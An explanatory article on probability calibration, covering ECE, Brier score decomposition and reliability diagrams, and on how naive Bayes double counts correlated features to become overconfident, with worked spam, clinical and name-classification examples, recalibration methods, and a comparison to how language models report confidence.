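# Naive Bayes Overconfidence and the Calibration of Probabilities That AI Systems Report

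## Calibration, log odds and the naive Bayes classifier

A naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistical program that sorts items such as emails into classes by multiplying the evidence from each of their features. The probabilities it produces tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem to have the same flaw. When a user asks one how likely its answer is to be right, the probability it gives is often too high. If the two flaws share a cause, a remedy for one might also work for the other.

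### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 80%, 80% turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the probability attached to the prediction. A single forecast cannot settle whether the condition holds. A dry day after a forecast of 80% rain does not make the forecast wrong, which is why Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, ask for a large and varied set of forecasts before anyone judges the forecaster.

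Overconfidence means that chosen answers are right less often than their probabilities imply. Weather forecasters knew about this problem long before computer scientists did. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

A forecaster's usefulness depends on both calibration and sharpness, which is how far the probabilities are from the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). Suppose Ames, Boyd and Cole each give a probability of rain for each of the same 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them.

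| Forecaster | Forecast of rain | Days | Days with rain | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Boyd | 80% | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| | 20% | 50 | 10 | | |
| Cole | 95% | 50 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.1825 |
| | 5% | 50 | 10 | | |

Ames forecasts the base rate of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Boyd is calibrated and also separates wet days from dry ones. Cole separates the days exactly as Boyd does but gives more extreme probabilities, so Cole is sharper than Boyd but overconfident. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, likewise treats sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone, so even a wrong forecast can be sharp.

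A reliability diagram shows the difference. The analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities into bins, then plots each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, as Boyd's two points do. Cole's points lie at (0.05, 0.20) and (0.95, 0.80), above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which is the typical shape of overconfidence. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 real rain forecasts from 1920 with a different error, in which the probabilities were slightly too low in most bins. For example, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

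Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. For forecasts of an event such as rain, the observed frequency replaces accuracy. Cole's score is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.05| = 0.15.

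Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that anyone can get a perfect ECE by always predicting the base rate, as Ames does. Lane also notes that the measured ECE of a model of fixed quality falls as the test set grows. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Binning conventions also vary. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while others put equal numbers of predictions in each bin. ECE figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

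The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier's original version summed the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2; the modern two-class version is half that.) On the days when Boyd says 80%, four in five contribute a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 and one in five contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. The days when he says 20% also average 0.16, because the same errors occur in the same proportions.

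The score also splits into three parts, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out for binned forecasts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three forecasters. Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed frequency in each bin and the base rate, which is zero for Ames and 0.3² = 0.09 for Boyd and Cole. (*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) uses "sharpness" for what meteorologists call resolution.) Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 for Cole and zero for the other two. Cole's total of 0.1825 is still better than Ames's 0.25. Anyone with Cole's record could recover Boyd's forecasts by relabelling each 95% as 80% and each 5% as 20%, whereas no relabelling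 would improve Ames's forecasts.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses counting to explain why Cole's error matters even if the sorting is sound. If forecasts are calibrated over a set of events with equal stakes, their sum equals the number of those events that will happen, though it doesn't show which ones. Over the full 100 days, Cole's forecasts add up to 50, which matches the number of events that happened. But someone who bets only on the 50 days when Cole says 95% expects to win 47 or 48 bets and wins 40.

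### From Bayes' rule to a sum of log odds

Take a spam filter, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the features of a message, for example whether it contains particular words. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of spam in light of those features:

P(spam | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(spam) × P(x₁, …, xₙ | spam) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

The same formula holds for genuine mail. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and leaves a statement about odds:

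P(spam | x₁, …, xₙ) / P(genuine | x₁, …, xₙ) = [P(spam) / P(genuine)] × [P(x₁, …, xₙ | spam) / P(x₁, …, xₙ | genuine)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, the odds before anyone reads the message. The second is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the message is spam than if it is genuine.

Up to this point the result is exact, and nothing about it is naive. The difficulty is practical. With 1,000 words, each present or absent, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and no mailbox is large enough to show how often each occurs in spam. For two words, the rules of probability allow the joint term to be written as

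P(x₁, x₂ | spam) = P(x₁ | spam) × P(x₂ | x₁, spam)

and the naive step is to replace the last factor with P(x₂ | spam). This is the assumption of conditional independence: once the true class is known, one feature tells nothing more about another. If it holds for every feature in both classes, the filter needs only 1,000 word frequencies per class.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so that, with natural logarithms, 50% corresponds to 0, 80% to 1.39, 95% to 2.94 and 99% to 4.60. On this scale the naive Bayes formula reads:

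posterior log odds = prior log odds + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | genuine)]

Each word adds its own log likelihood ratio, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in genuine mail. This ratio does not depend on which other words are present.

Suppose 20% of mail is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 1 to 4. The word "prize" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of genuine mail, a likelihood ratio of 20. The word "claim" appears in 15% of spam and 3% of genuine mail, a ratio of 5. For a message with both words, naive Bayes gives odds of 1/4 × 20 × 5 = 25, or a probability of 25/26, about 96%. In log odds, the calculation is −1.39 + 3.00 + 1.61 = 3.22. Counting messages gives the same result. Of 100,000 messages, 20,000 are spam and 80,000 are genuine. If the words are independent within each class, both appear in 600 spam messages (20% of 15% of 20,000)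 and 24 genuine ones, so 600 of the 624 messages with both words are spam.

Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class, but they can still be strongly correlated across all the data. In this mailbox, "claim" appears in 5.4% of all messages but in 13% of those that contain "prize", because messages with "prize" are more likely to be spam, and spam contains "claim" more often. Whether or not "prize" is present, "claim" appears in 15% of spam and 3% of genuine mail. The assumption fails when two words are still correlated within a class, for example because a stock phrase contains both.

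The exact probability matters when someone acts on it. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for action follows directly from how bad each kind of mistake is. If blocking a genuine message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should block only above 90%. "Prize" alone brings the message to 83%, and adding "claim" raises it above 90%. The decision therefore depends on whether "claim" deserves its full factor of 5. In practice the assumption behind that factor often fails, and Lane quotes the computer scientist Peter Flach's judgment that naive Bayes is "technically neither probabilistic nor Bayesian".

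### Four measures of a language model's confidence

A spam filter of this kind has one probability to examine, but researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities in a language model, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step its output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The token probability of an answer comes from these numbers, whether or not the model's text includes a probability. If the answer has several tokens, researchers have to combine their probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.6 for two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, while multiplying them would give 0.36.

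Neither figure is quite the probability that the answer is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about fact. If a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options largely remove this problem, because the whole answer is a single letter.

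A different approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A). This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a judgement on the answer rather than of the answer's wording, so paraphrases no longer split the probability between them.

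Stated confidence is the probability a language model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 is given the subtraction 952 − 55 and outputs "897" with a confidence of "61%". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests a number from 0 to 100 for a proposed answer; the researchers then divide that number by 100. The stated number is itself generated text, and nothing in how a model generates text forces "61%" to match the probability that the output layer gave to "897". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between the two probabilities, with the stated one less reliable.

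The last measure is agreement among repeated samples. Researchers put the same question to a model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and take the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 40 of 50 samples give 897, agreement is 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that this measure is popular partly because it works with the many commercial services that do not reveal token probabilities.

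The minimum possible agreement depends on the number of answer options. With four options, the most common answer must get at least a quarter of the samples. Agreement can also be high when the answer is wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least four-fifths of the 50 samples agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs.

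Confidence measures can perform very differently on the same answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions and measured how often each measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, while agreement with three further samples scored 0.765 and 0.790. Ding found no such advantage for stated confidence on 50 of the harder GPQA questions, where agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19, with margins of error wide enough to cover the differences. Both samples are small, but together they suggest that no measure is best everywhere. Good ranking also doesn't imply good calibration, since Cole ranks days as well as Boyd but their calibration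 differs.

The comparison with naive Bayes mainly concerns stated confidence, the number that a user sees and may act on. According to the double-counting explanation, this number is too high because a language model, like naive Bayes, adds the full weight of each piece of evidence even when it overlaps with other evidence. The rival explanation is that the excess comes from training, especially the post-training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, and from how users and researchers ask the model to report its confidence.

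## Why double counting makes naive Bayes overconfident

When two features carry the same information, most obviously when one is an exact copy of the other, naive Bayes counts that information twice. Its probability then ends up closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence justifies.

### A copied feature

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. A test comes back positive for 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds of disease from 1 to 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 0.80.

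Now suppose a clerk enters each result in the database twice, in columns with different names. Naive Bayes treats the columns as separate tests, so for a positive result it multiplies the odds by 4 twice and gives a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. With five copies, the odds are 4⁵ = 1,024 and the probability is 0.999. The copies add no information about the patient, and the proportion of patients with a positive result who have the disease is still 80%.

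A negative result is equally informative in the other direction, so the scores for all patients are easy to work out:

| Copies of the result | Odds after a positive result | Probability from naive Bayes | Patients with a positive result who have the disease | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.94 | 80% | 0.14 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.98 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.194 |
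| 5 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The program makes the same diagnoses with one copy or five. It diagnoses the disease after every positive result and is right 80% of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the fault.

More data would not help either. Naive Bayes estimates the frequencies in each column separately, without measuring whether the columns are correlated. A million extra records would only make the estimated ratio of 4 more precise in both columns.

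Sutton and McCallum (2010) make the repeated-feature argument in their tutorial *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*. If naive Bayes is trained on data in which every feature occurs twice, its confidence rises although the data contain no new information. They add that the problem can be worse in models that label a whole sequence, such as the words of a sentence, because these models combine estimates from many positions, and overconfident estimates may be hard to combine sensibly.

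*Over Confidence in Naive Bayes* (2017) turns the argument into an exercise: show that, with equal prior probabilities for all classes, repeating every feature once makes the classifier more confident in the class it predicts. The proof is short. Let p₁, …, p_K be the original posterior probabilities of the K classes, with p₁ the largest. Because the priors are equal, each posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the features in that class. Repeating the features squares every likelihood, so the new probability of the predicted class is

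p₁′ = p₁² / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

None of the probabilities exceeds p₁, so the denominator is at most p₁ × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K), which equals p₁. Therefore p₁′ is at least p₁²/p₁ = p₁. The two are equal only if every class that is still possible has the same probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. (With unequal priors, doubling evidence against the favoured class can lower confidence instead.)

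### Features that partly overlap

Exact copies are rare in practice, but partial overlap is common. For two words in an email, the correct calculation is

posterior log odds = prior log odds + log [P(x₁ | spam) / P(x₁ | genuine)] + log [P(x₂ | x₁, spam) / P(x₂ | x₁, genuine)]

The last term is the weight of the second word given the first. Naive Bayes drops x₁ from that term, so it gives the second word the weight it would have on its own. If the two words carry some of the same information, the sum includes that information twice.

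Double counting can affect a decision, as the mailbox from the previous section shows. With likelihood ratios of 20 for "prize" and 5 for "claim", naive Bayes gave a message containing both words a 96% probability of being spam. Suppose that scams and honest raffles both often use the phrase "claim your prize", so that "claim" appears in 2,000 of the 4,000 spam messages with "prize" and 240 of the 800 genuine ones.

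After "prize", the word "claim" now multiplies the odds by only 50%/30%, or 1.67. Of the 2,240 messages with both words, 2,000 are spam, so the correct probability is 89%. Naive Bayes still gives 96%, because each word on its own is as common as before. A filter meant to block only messages with a spam probability above 90% will therefore block these when it should deliver them. Naive Bayes overestimates the probability here because the phrase is also common in genuine mail. If only spammers used the phrase, naive Bayes would underestimate it.

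### Overlapping symptoms in medical diagnosis

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before spam filters, when they wanted computers to diagnose patients with acute abdominal pain from their symptoms. Most programs for computer diagnosis used naive Bayes, which Gammerman and Thatcher call "Simple Bayes" in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*.

The reason, as with spam, was the number of possible combinations. In *Test reduction*, a *British Medical Journal* article, Spicer (1980) calculates that one program's fairly modest list of symptoms could produce about 10¹⁷ patterns, at a time when the world had 4 billion people.

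Spicer's main example has only three signs, so he could count the patients with each combination of signs. The patients came to Northwick Park Hospital with abdominal pain, and about 60% needed admission. The signs were the severity of the pain, whether it was getting better or worse, and guarding (tensing of the abdominal muscles). Doctors found guarding in 79% of the patients who needed admission and 12.5% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 6.3.

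Spicer treats these three signs as independent, and multiplying their frequencies adds little error. For a patient with moderate, worsening pain and guarding, the observed frequency of the whole pattern gives a 91% probability of needing admission, while the product of the separate frequencies gives 94%.

A longer list of signs would lead to double counting. Spicer warns that abdominal rigidity and rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor releases pressure) are not independent of guarding or of each other, and that some clinicians might not regard rigidity as distinct from guarding. If a program lists rigidity as a fourth sign, with the same ratio of 6.3, the probability for this patient rises from 94% to 99%, although the doctor has felt the tense muscles only once. The program counts the same evidence twice, as with the copied test result, but here there was no clerical error.

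Spicer nevertheless reports that the independence assumption gave very useful results in practice, even when doctors knew it was quite untrue. Users mostly wanted the possible diagnoses in the right order, so the exact probabilities hardly mattered. He writes that the probabilities would matter as soon as someone combined them with costs to put a value on a test or a wrong decision.

A later study of heart disease found the same split between ranking and probability, but it is weaker evidence of double counting than it first appears. Detrano and colleagues (1986) studied 303 patients whose doctors had referred them for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Each patient also had three less invasive tests. The researchers estimated the probability of severe disease for 151 of the patients in four ways:

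| Method | Probability before the tests | Weight of the tests | Assumes independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published figures | Published figures | Yes |
| 2 | Published figures | The other 152 patients | Yes |
| 3 | The other 152 patients | The other 152 patients | No |
| 4 | Published figures | The other 152 patients | No |

All four methods ranked the patients equally well, but method 3 gave the most accurate probabilities and method 1 the least accurate. Much of method 1's error probably came from the published figures, which did not suit these patients, rather than from assuming independence. Methods 2 and 4 give the closest comparison for judging that assumption, since both start from published figures and take the weight of the tests from the same patients, and their probabilities were about equally accurate. With only three tests, there was also little room for evidence to accumulate.

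### Longer documents and more extreme odds

A news story has hundreds of words, and stories about the same subject tend to use the same ones. Bennett (2000), in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that the posterior approaches 0 or 1 exponentially as a document gets longer. If each word multiplies the odds of a class by an average of 1.1, even odds become about 14,000 to 1 after 100 words and 190 million to 1 after 200.

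That growth would be correct if every word added new information. But once a story has mentioned "wheat", "harvest" and "bushels", the word "grain" adds little information about the story's subject, and naive Bayes still multiplies the odds by the full ratio for "grain". Bennett argues that the estimates grow too quickly essentially because of the independence assumption.

A simple model shows how large the gap can become. Take n numerical features, each with a bell-shaped distribution that has the same spread in both classes. All the features separate the classes equally well, and within each class every pair has the same correlation ρ. With an even prior, the correct log odds are then

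correct log odds = naive log odds / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the two are equal. If ρ is 1, all the features are copies and the naive figure is n times too large. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible for any one pair, matters a great deal when there are many features. Suppose each feature adds 0.2 to the naive log odds:

| Features | Naive log odds | Naive probability | Correct log odds | Correct probability |
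|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.80 | 69% |
| 24 | 4.8 | 99.2% | 1.45 | 81% |
| 200 | 40 | over 99.9999999% | 1.91 | 87% |

As the classifier uses more features of this kind, the naive log odds grow without limit, but the correct log odds can never pass 0.2/0.1 = 2, a probability of about 88%. Words in a document don't follow this model exactly, but they overlap in a similar way.

Extreme probabilities can be right, because most news stories plainly don't belong to most subjects. But few tests are large enough to justify odds of 190 million to 1. A classifier could make 100,000 decisions at such odds without an error and still have an error rate of one in a million.

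Bennett also studied a family of formulas meant to slow the growth. He estimated their parameters by maximum likelihood, which means he chose the values that made the observed data most probable.

### Adding features to the same task

If double counting is the cause, calibration should get worse as a classifier receives more overlapping features. Carlos (2015), in *Perplexed Bayes Classifier*, varied the number of features in a program that guesses gender from first names. Features taken from a single name almost inevitably overlap; the last two letters, for example, include the last letter. He trained the program on 6,354 names and tested it on another 1,590.

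Carlos also tested a modified classifier that shrinks the evidence by raising each class's naive Bayes score to a power below 1 and then rescaling the scores to add up to 1. With two classes, this multiplies the log odds by a constant such as 0.3. The larger score stays larger, so the modified classifier makes the same decisions as naive Bayes and differs only in its probabilities. Carlos chose the constant using separate validation data.

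The table shows the root mean squared distance between the probabilities and the observed frequencies, where zero is perfect:

| Features | Accuracy | Calibration error, naive Bayes | Calibration error, shrunken log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.5% | 0.016 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 81.5% | 0.093 | 0.043 |
| 21 | 85.7% | 0.173 | 0.049 |
| 24 | 84.5% | 0.164 | 0.064 |

Between 6 and 21 features, accuracy rose by 14 percentage points while the calibration error became about eleven times as large. The added features therefore contained useful information, but naive Bayes gave them too much weight. The last column fits this explanation too, since shrinking the log odds made calibration worse with 6 features, when there was little to correct, and much better with 12 or more. Naive Bayes's calibration improved slightly between 21 and 24 features, which breaks the trend, but a difference of 0.009 on 1,590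 names may be chance.

Carlos also counted how often naive Bayes was right at each level of confidence, with an average of 24 features:

| Confidence | Names | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 26 | 50% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 22 | 36% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 26 | 50% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 42 | 52% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1,474 | 88% |

Naive Bayes gave a confidence above 0.9 to 93% of the names and was wrong about 178 of them. A calibrated classifier would have made at most 147 errors in that group, and far fewer if most of the confidences were close to 1. The guesses for the other 116 names were no better than coin tosses, even when the confidence was above 0.8.

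The experiment used a single small data set, but unlike a comparison of different tasks, it kept the names and the method the same while changing the number of features, so neither can explain why calibration got worse.

### Comparison with other classifiers

Other classifiers might also become overconfident on data like these, so it helps to compare them with naive Bayes on the same problems. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) did this in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, testing naive Bayes and nine other learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, two medical data sets and a particle physics problem. They trained every model on 4,000 cases, used 1,000 more to correct the probabilities, and tested on between 4,366 and 35,222 further cases. They tried many settings for the methods and, for their reliability diagrams, picked the best-calibrated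 model for each method and problem, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the differences in calibration between methods.

Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities toward 0 and 1, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute to the independence assumption. Boosted decision trees and support vector machines, two methods designed to keep the classes as far apart as possible, instead produced too many probabilities near the middle. Neural networks, which in 2005 were far smaller than today's, were well calibrated on nearly every problem without correction. Logistic regression and bagged trees, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were too.

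Like naive Bayes, logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature to get the log odds. Sutton and McCallum point out that with discrete features the two methods can represent exactly the same classifiers and differ only in how they choose the weights. Logistic regression chooses all the weights together to fit the classes in the training data, whereas naive Bayes sets each one without regard to the others. Adding evidence on the log-odds scale therefore causes overconfidence only if the weights ignore the overlap between features.

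Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana did not measure how strongly the features in each problem depended on one another, so they can't rule out other causes of overconfidence, such as a wrong assumption about the distribution of a numerical feature. Together with Carlos's results, however, their comparison makes double counting the most likely main cause.

The 1,000 extra cases allowed them to test two ways of repairing the probabilities. Platt scaling takes a classifier's output f and replaces it with

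1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

where the researcher fits A and B to the extra cases. The result is always an S-shaped curve, flat at the ends and steep in the middle. Isotonic regression accepts any curve that never falls. It sorts the cases by output and merges neighbours until the share of positive cases never decreases from one group to the next.

Platt scaling suits boosted trees, but naive Bayes needs a curve of the opposite shape. For the test result that the clerk entered twice, the correct repair is to halve the log odds, which turns 0.94 into 0.80 and 0.06 into 0.20 but leaves 0.50 where it is. The curve of corrected against original probability is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Platt scaling still improved naive Bayes, but isotonic regression did better when there were enough cases to fit it.

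Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of cases from 32 to 8,192 to find out how many that takes. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the method, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression for all nine methods they plotted, because the more flexible isotonic curve fit chance patterns in the data. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression always did at least as well.

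Both repairs greatly improved the probabilities from naive Bayes, but neither could fully correct them. One reason is that double counting can also put cases in the wrong order. In the mailbox where "claim" and "prize" overlap, naive Bayes gives a message with both words odds of 25, although the correct odds are about 8. Suppose another message contains "prize" and "winner", where "winner" has a likelihood ratio of 3 and is independent of "prize" within each class. Naive Bayes correctly gives this message odds of 15. It therefore ranks the first message as more likely to be spam, although the second is actually more likely, and a curve that never falls cannot reverse that order.

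## When dependence does not make naive Bayes overconfident

When features violate the conditional independence assumption, naive Bayes can be overconfident, but its probabilities can also be correct or less extreme than they should be. Researchers often treat dependence between features as the warning sign of overconfidence. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), for example, recalibrates its naive Bayes models because they can be overconfident, "especially when the conditional independence assumption is violated".

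The mailbox from the previous sections can produce all three results. Of its 20,000 spam messages, 2,000 contain both "prize" and "claim", which is 3.3 times as many as independence would predict. The correct probability of spam for such a message depends on how often the two words also occur together in genuine mail:

| Genuine messages with both words | Multiple of the number that independence predicts | Correct probability of spam | Naive Bayes |
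|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 98.8% | 96% |
| 80 | 3.3 | 96% | 96% |
| 240 | 10 | 89% | 96% |

In the middle row, the words depend strongly on each other in both classes, yet naive Bayes gives exactly the right answer. The dependence raises the joint frequency by the same factor in each class, so the factor cancels out of the odds. But the table covers only messages that contain both words. To find out whether a classifier is overconfident overall, we need a model that covers every combination of features.

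### The condition for bell-shaped features

Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with equal prior probabilities. Within each class, feature xᵢ has a normal distribution with mean yμᵢ and variance 1, so the size of μᵢ shows how well the feature separates the classes. The matrix Σ contains the correlations ρᵢⱼ between features within a class and is the same for both classes. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) uses this model to study error rates, but the model also gives an exact condition for calibration.

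The log likelihood ratio of a single feature works out to 2μᵢxᵢ. Naive Bayes adds these up, so its log odds are

S = 2(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + … + μₖxₖ) = 2μᵀx

Calibration depends on how often y is 1 among all the cases with the same S. If the features are jointly normal, S is normal too. Its average is 2yμᵀμ, where μᵀμ is the sum of the squared μᵢ, and its variance is 4μᵀΣμ. When a normal quantity has average m in one class and −m in the other, with variance v in both, a value S implies log odds of 2mS/v. Substituting the average and variance gives

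correct log odds, given S = S × μᵀμ / μᵀΣμ

Naive Bayes is therefore overconfident if μᵀΣμ is greater than μᵀμ, calibrated if the two are equal and underconfident if μᵀΣμ is smaller. Writing out the product shows what decides this:

μᵀΣμ = μᵀμ + 2 × (the sum of ρᵢⱼμᵢμⱼ over all pairs of features)

A pair of features adds to overconfidence if random deviations in the two features tend to push the classifier toward the same class, and reduces it if they tend to push in opposite directions. Only the total over all pairs matters, so a data set can contain many strong correlations and still produce calibrated probabilities. Stephens, Huerta and Linares (2018), in *When Is the Naive Bayes Approximation Not so Naive?*, describe the same kind of cancellation in a more general setting. They measure the error that the independence assumption causes in small groups of features and show how these errors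 combine or cancel in the full classifier.

### Errors that reinforce or cancel each other

In the simplest case, k features are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The naive log odds are then 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the correct log odds. The previous section's table of growing feature counts uses this formula. The correlation can also be negative.

Suppose a disease raises the levels of two substances in the blood. If dehydration concentrates both, a dehydrated patient has two high readings for a reason unrelated to the disease, and the correlation is positive. If instead the body converts one substance into the other at a rate that varies from person to person, a patient with a low level of one tends to have a high level of the other. The correlation is then negative, and adding the two readings cancels some of the variation unrelated to the disease.

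The table shows what naive Bayes reports when the correct probability is 88%, which corresponds to log odds of 2:

| Correlation | Naive log odds | Naive probability | Independent features that would be equally informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 73% | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 1 |

When the two readings have a correlation of −0.5, naive Bayes is underconfident because it counts them as two independent readings, when together they are as informative as four.

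The last column gives the effective number of independent features, k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The idea comes from research on combining expert opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources with normally distributed errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If k experts make errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. For n independent experts, that variance is 1/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

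When sources have a positive correlation ρ, their effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.1, 200 features are worth 9.6 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 10. At 0.5 the limit is 2. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising because it means that another correlated forecaster usually adds very little.

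If every pair among k features has the same correlation, that correlation cannot fall below −1/(k − 1), because three or more quantities cannot all move in opposite directions. The limit is −1 for two features and about −0.005 for 200. Very small negative correlations could still cause underconfidence if every pair had them, but a single influence that raises all the features, such as dehydration, easily produces much larger positive correlations. This helps explain why overconfidence is the more familiar fault when a classifier has many features that favor the same class.

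### Mutually exclusive features

A negative correlation does not guarantee underconfidence, because the signs of μᵢ and μⱼ matter too. Suppose the clerk who entered test results twice had instead used one column for "positive" and another for "negative". Each patient has a 1 in one column and a 0 in the other, so the correlation is −1. Yet the second column repeats the first with the labels reversed, and naive Bayes counts the result twice. In the formula, one μ is positive and the other negative, so ρᵢⱼμᵢμⱼ is positive. (These features are not bell-shaped, but the signs work in the same way.)

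This can happen in practice when a program one-hot encodes a category such as eye colour, replacing it with a column for each colour and putting a 1 in the column that applies. In *Naïve Bayes Classifiers and One-hot Encoding of Categorical Variables*, Williams (2024) compared naive Bayes on such columns with the correct calculation, which treats the category as one feature. He generated 100 random problems with four classes and a feature with three possible values. The encoded version gave its most probable class a higher probability than the correct version did in 82.0% of cases, but the two versions chose different classes in only 12.33%. With ten possible values, the figures were 74.7% and 2.50%.

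Williams reports that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, makes this error if the user applies one-hot encoding first, and that the R package fastNaiveBayes applies the encoding to non-numeric columns itself. With several encoded categories, the excess grows if their evidence favours the same class and tends to cancel if they conflict, so even here overcounting does not make every prediction more confident.

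### Calibrated probabilities that waste information

If only one feature's mean differs between the classes, every product μᵢμⱼ with i ≠ j is zero, so μᵀΣμ equals μᵀμ and naive Bayes is calibrated whatever the correlations are.

For example, imagine that a disease and recent exercise both raise the level of a substance in the blood, while heart rate depends on exercise but not on the disease. Within each class, heart rate and the substance have a correlation of 0.8. Heart rate is equally distributed in sick and healthy patients, so naive Bayes gives it no weight. But it shows how much of a high blood reading exercise might explain, and the correct log odds, for a separation of μ₁, make use of this:

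correct log odds = 2μ₁(x₁ − ρx₂) / (1 − ρ²)

When μ₁ = 1, naive Bayes gives every patient with a blood reading of x₁ = 1 an 88% probability of disease. The correct probability is 99.6% for a patient with an average heart rate (x₂ = 0) and 75% for one whose heart rate is one standard deviation above average (x₂ = 1). Over all patients with this blood reading, 88% have the disease, so the naive probability is calibrated, but it fails to separate patients whom a better method could tell apart. Fan and colleagues' formulas give an error rate of 16% for the blood reading alone and 5% for the best use of both measurements.

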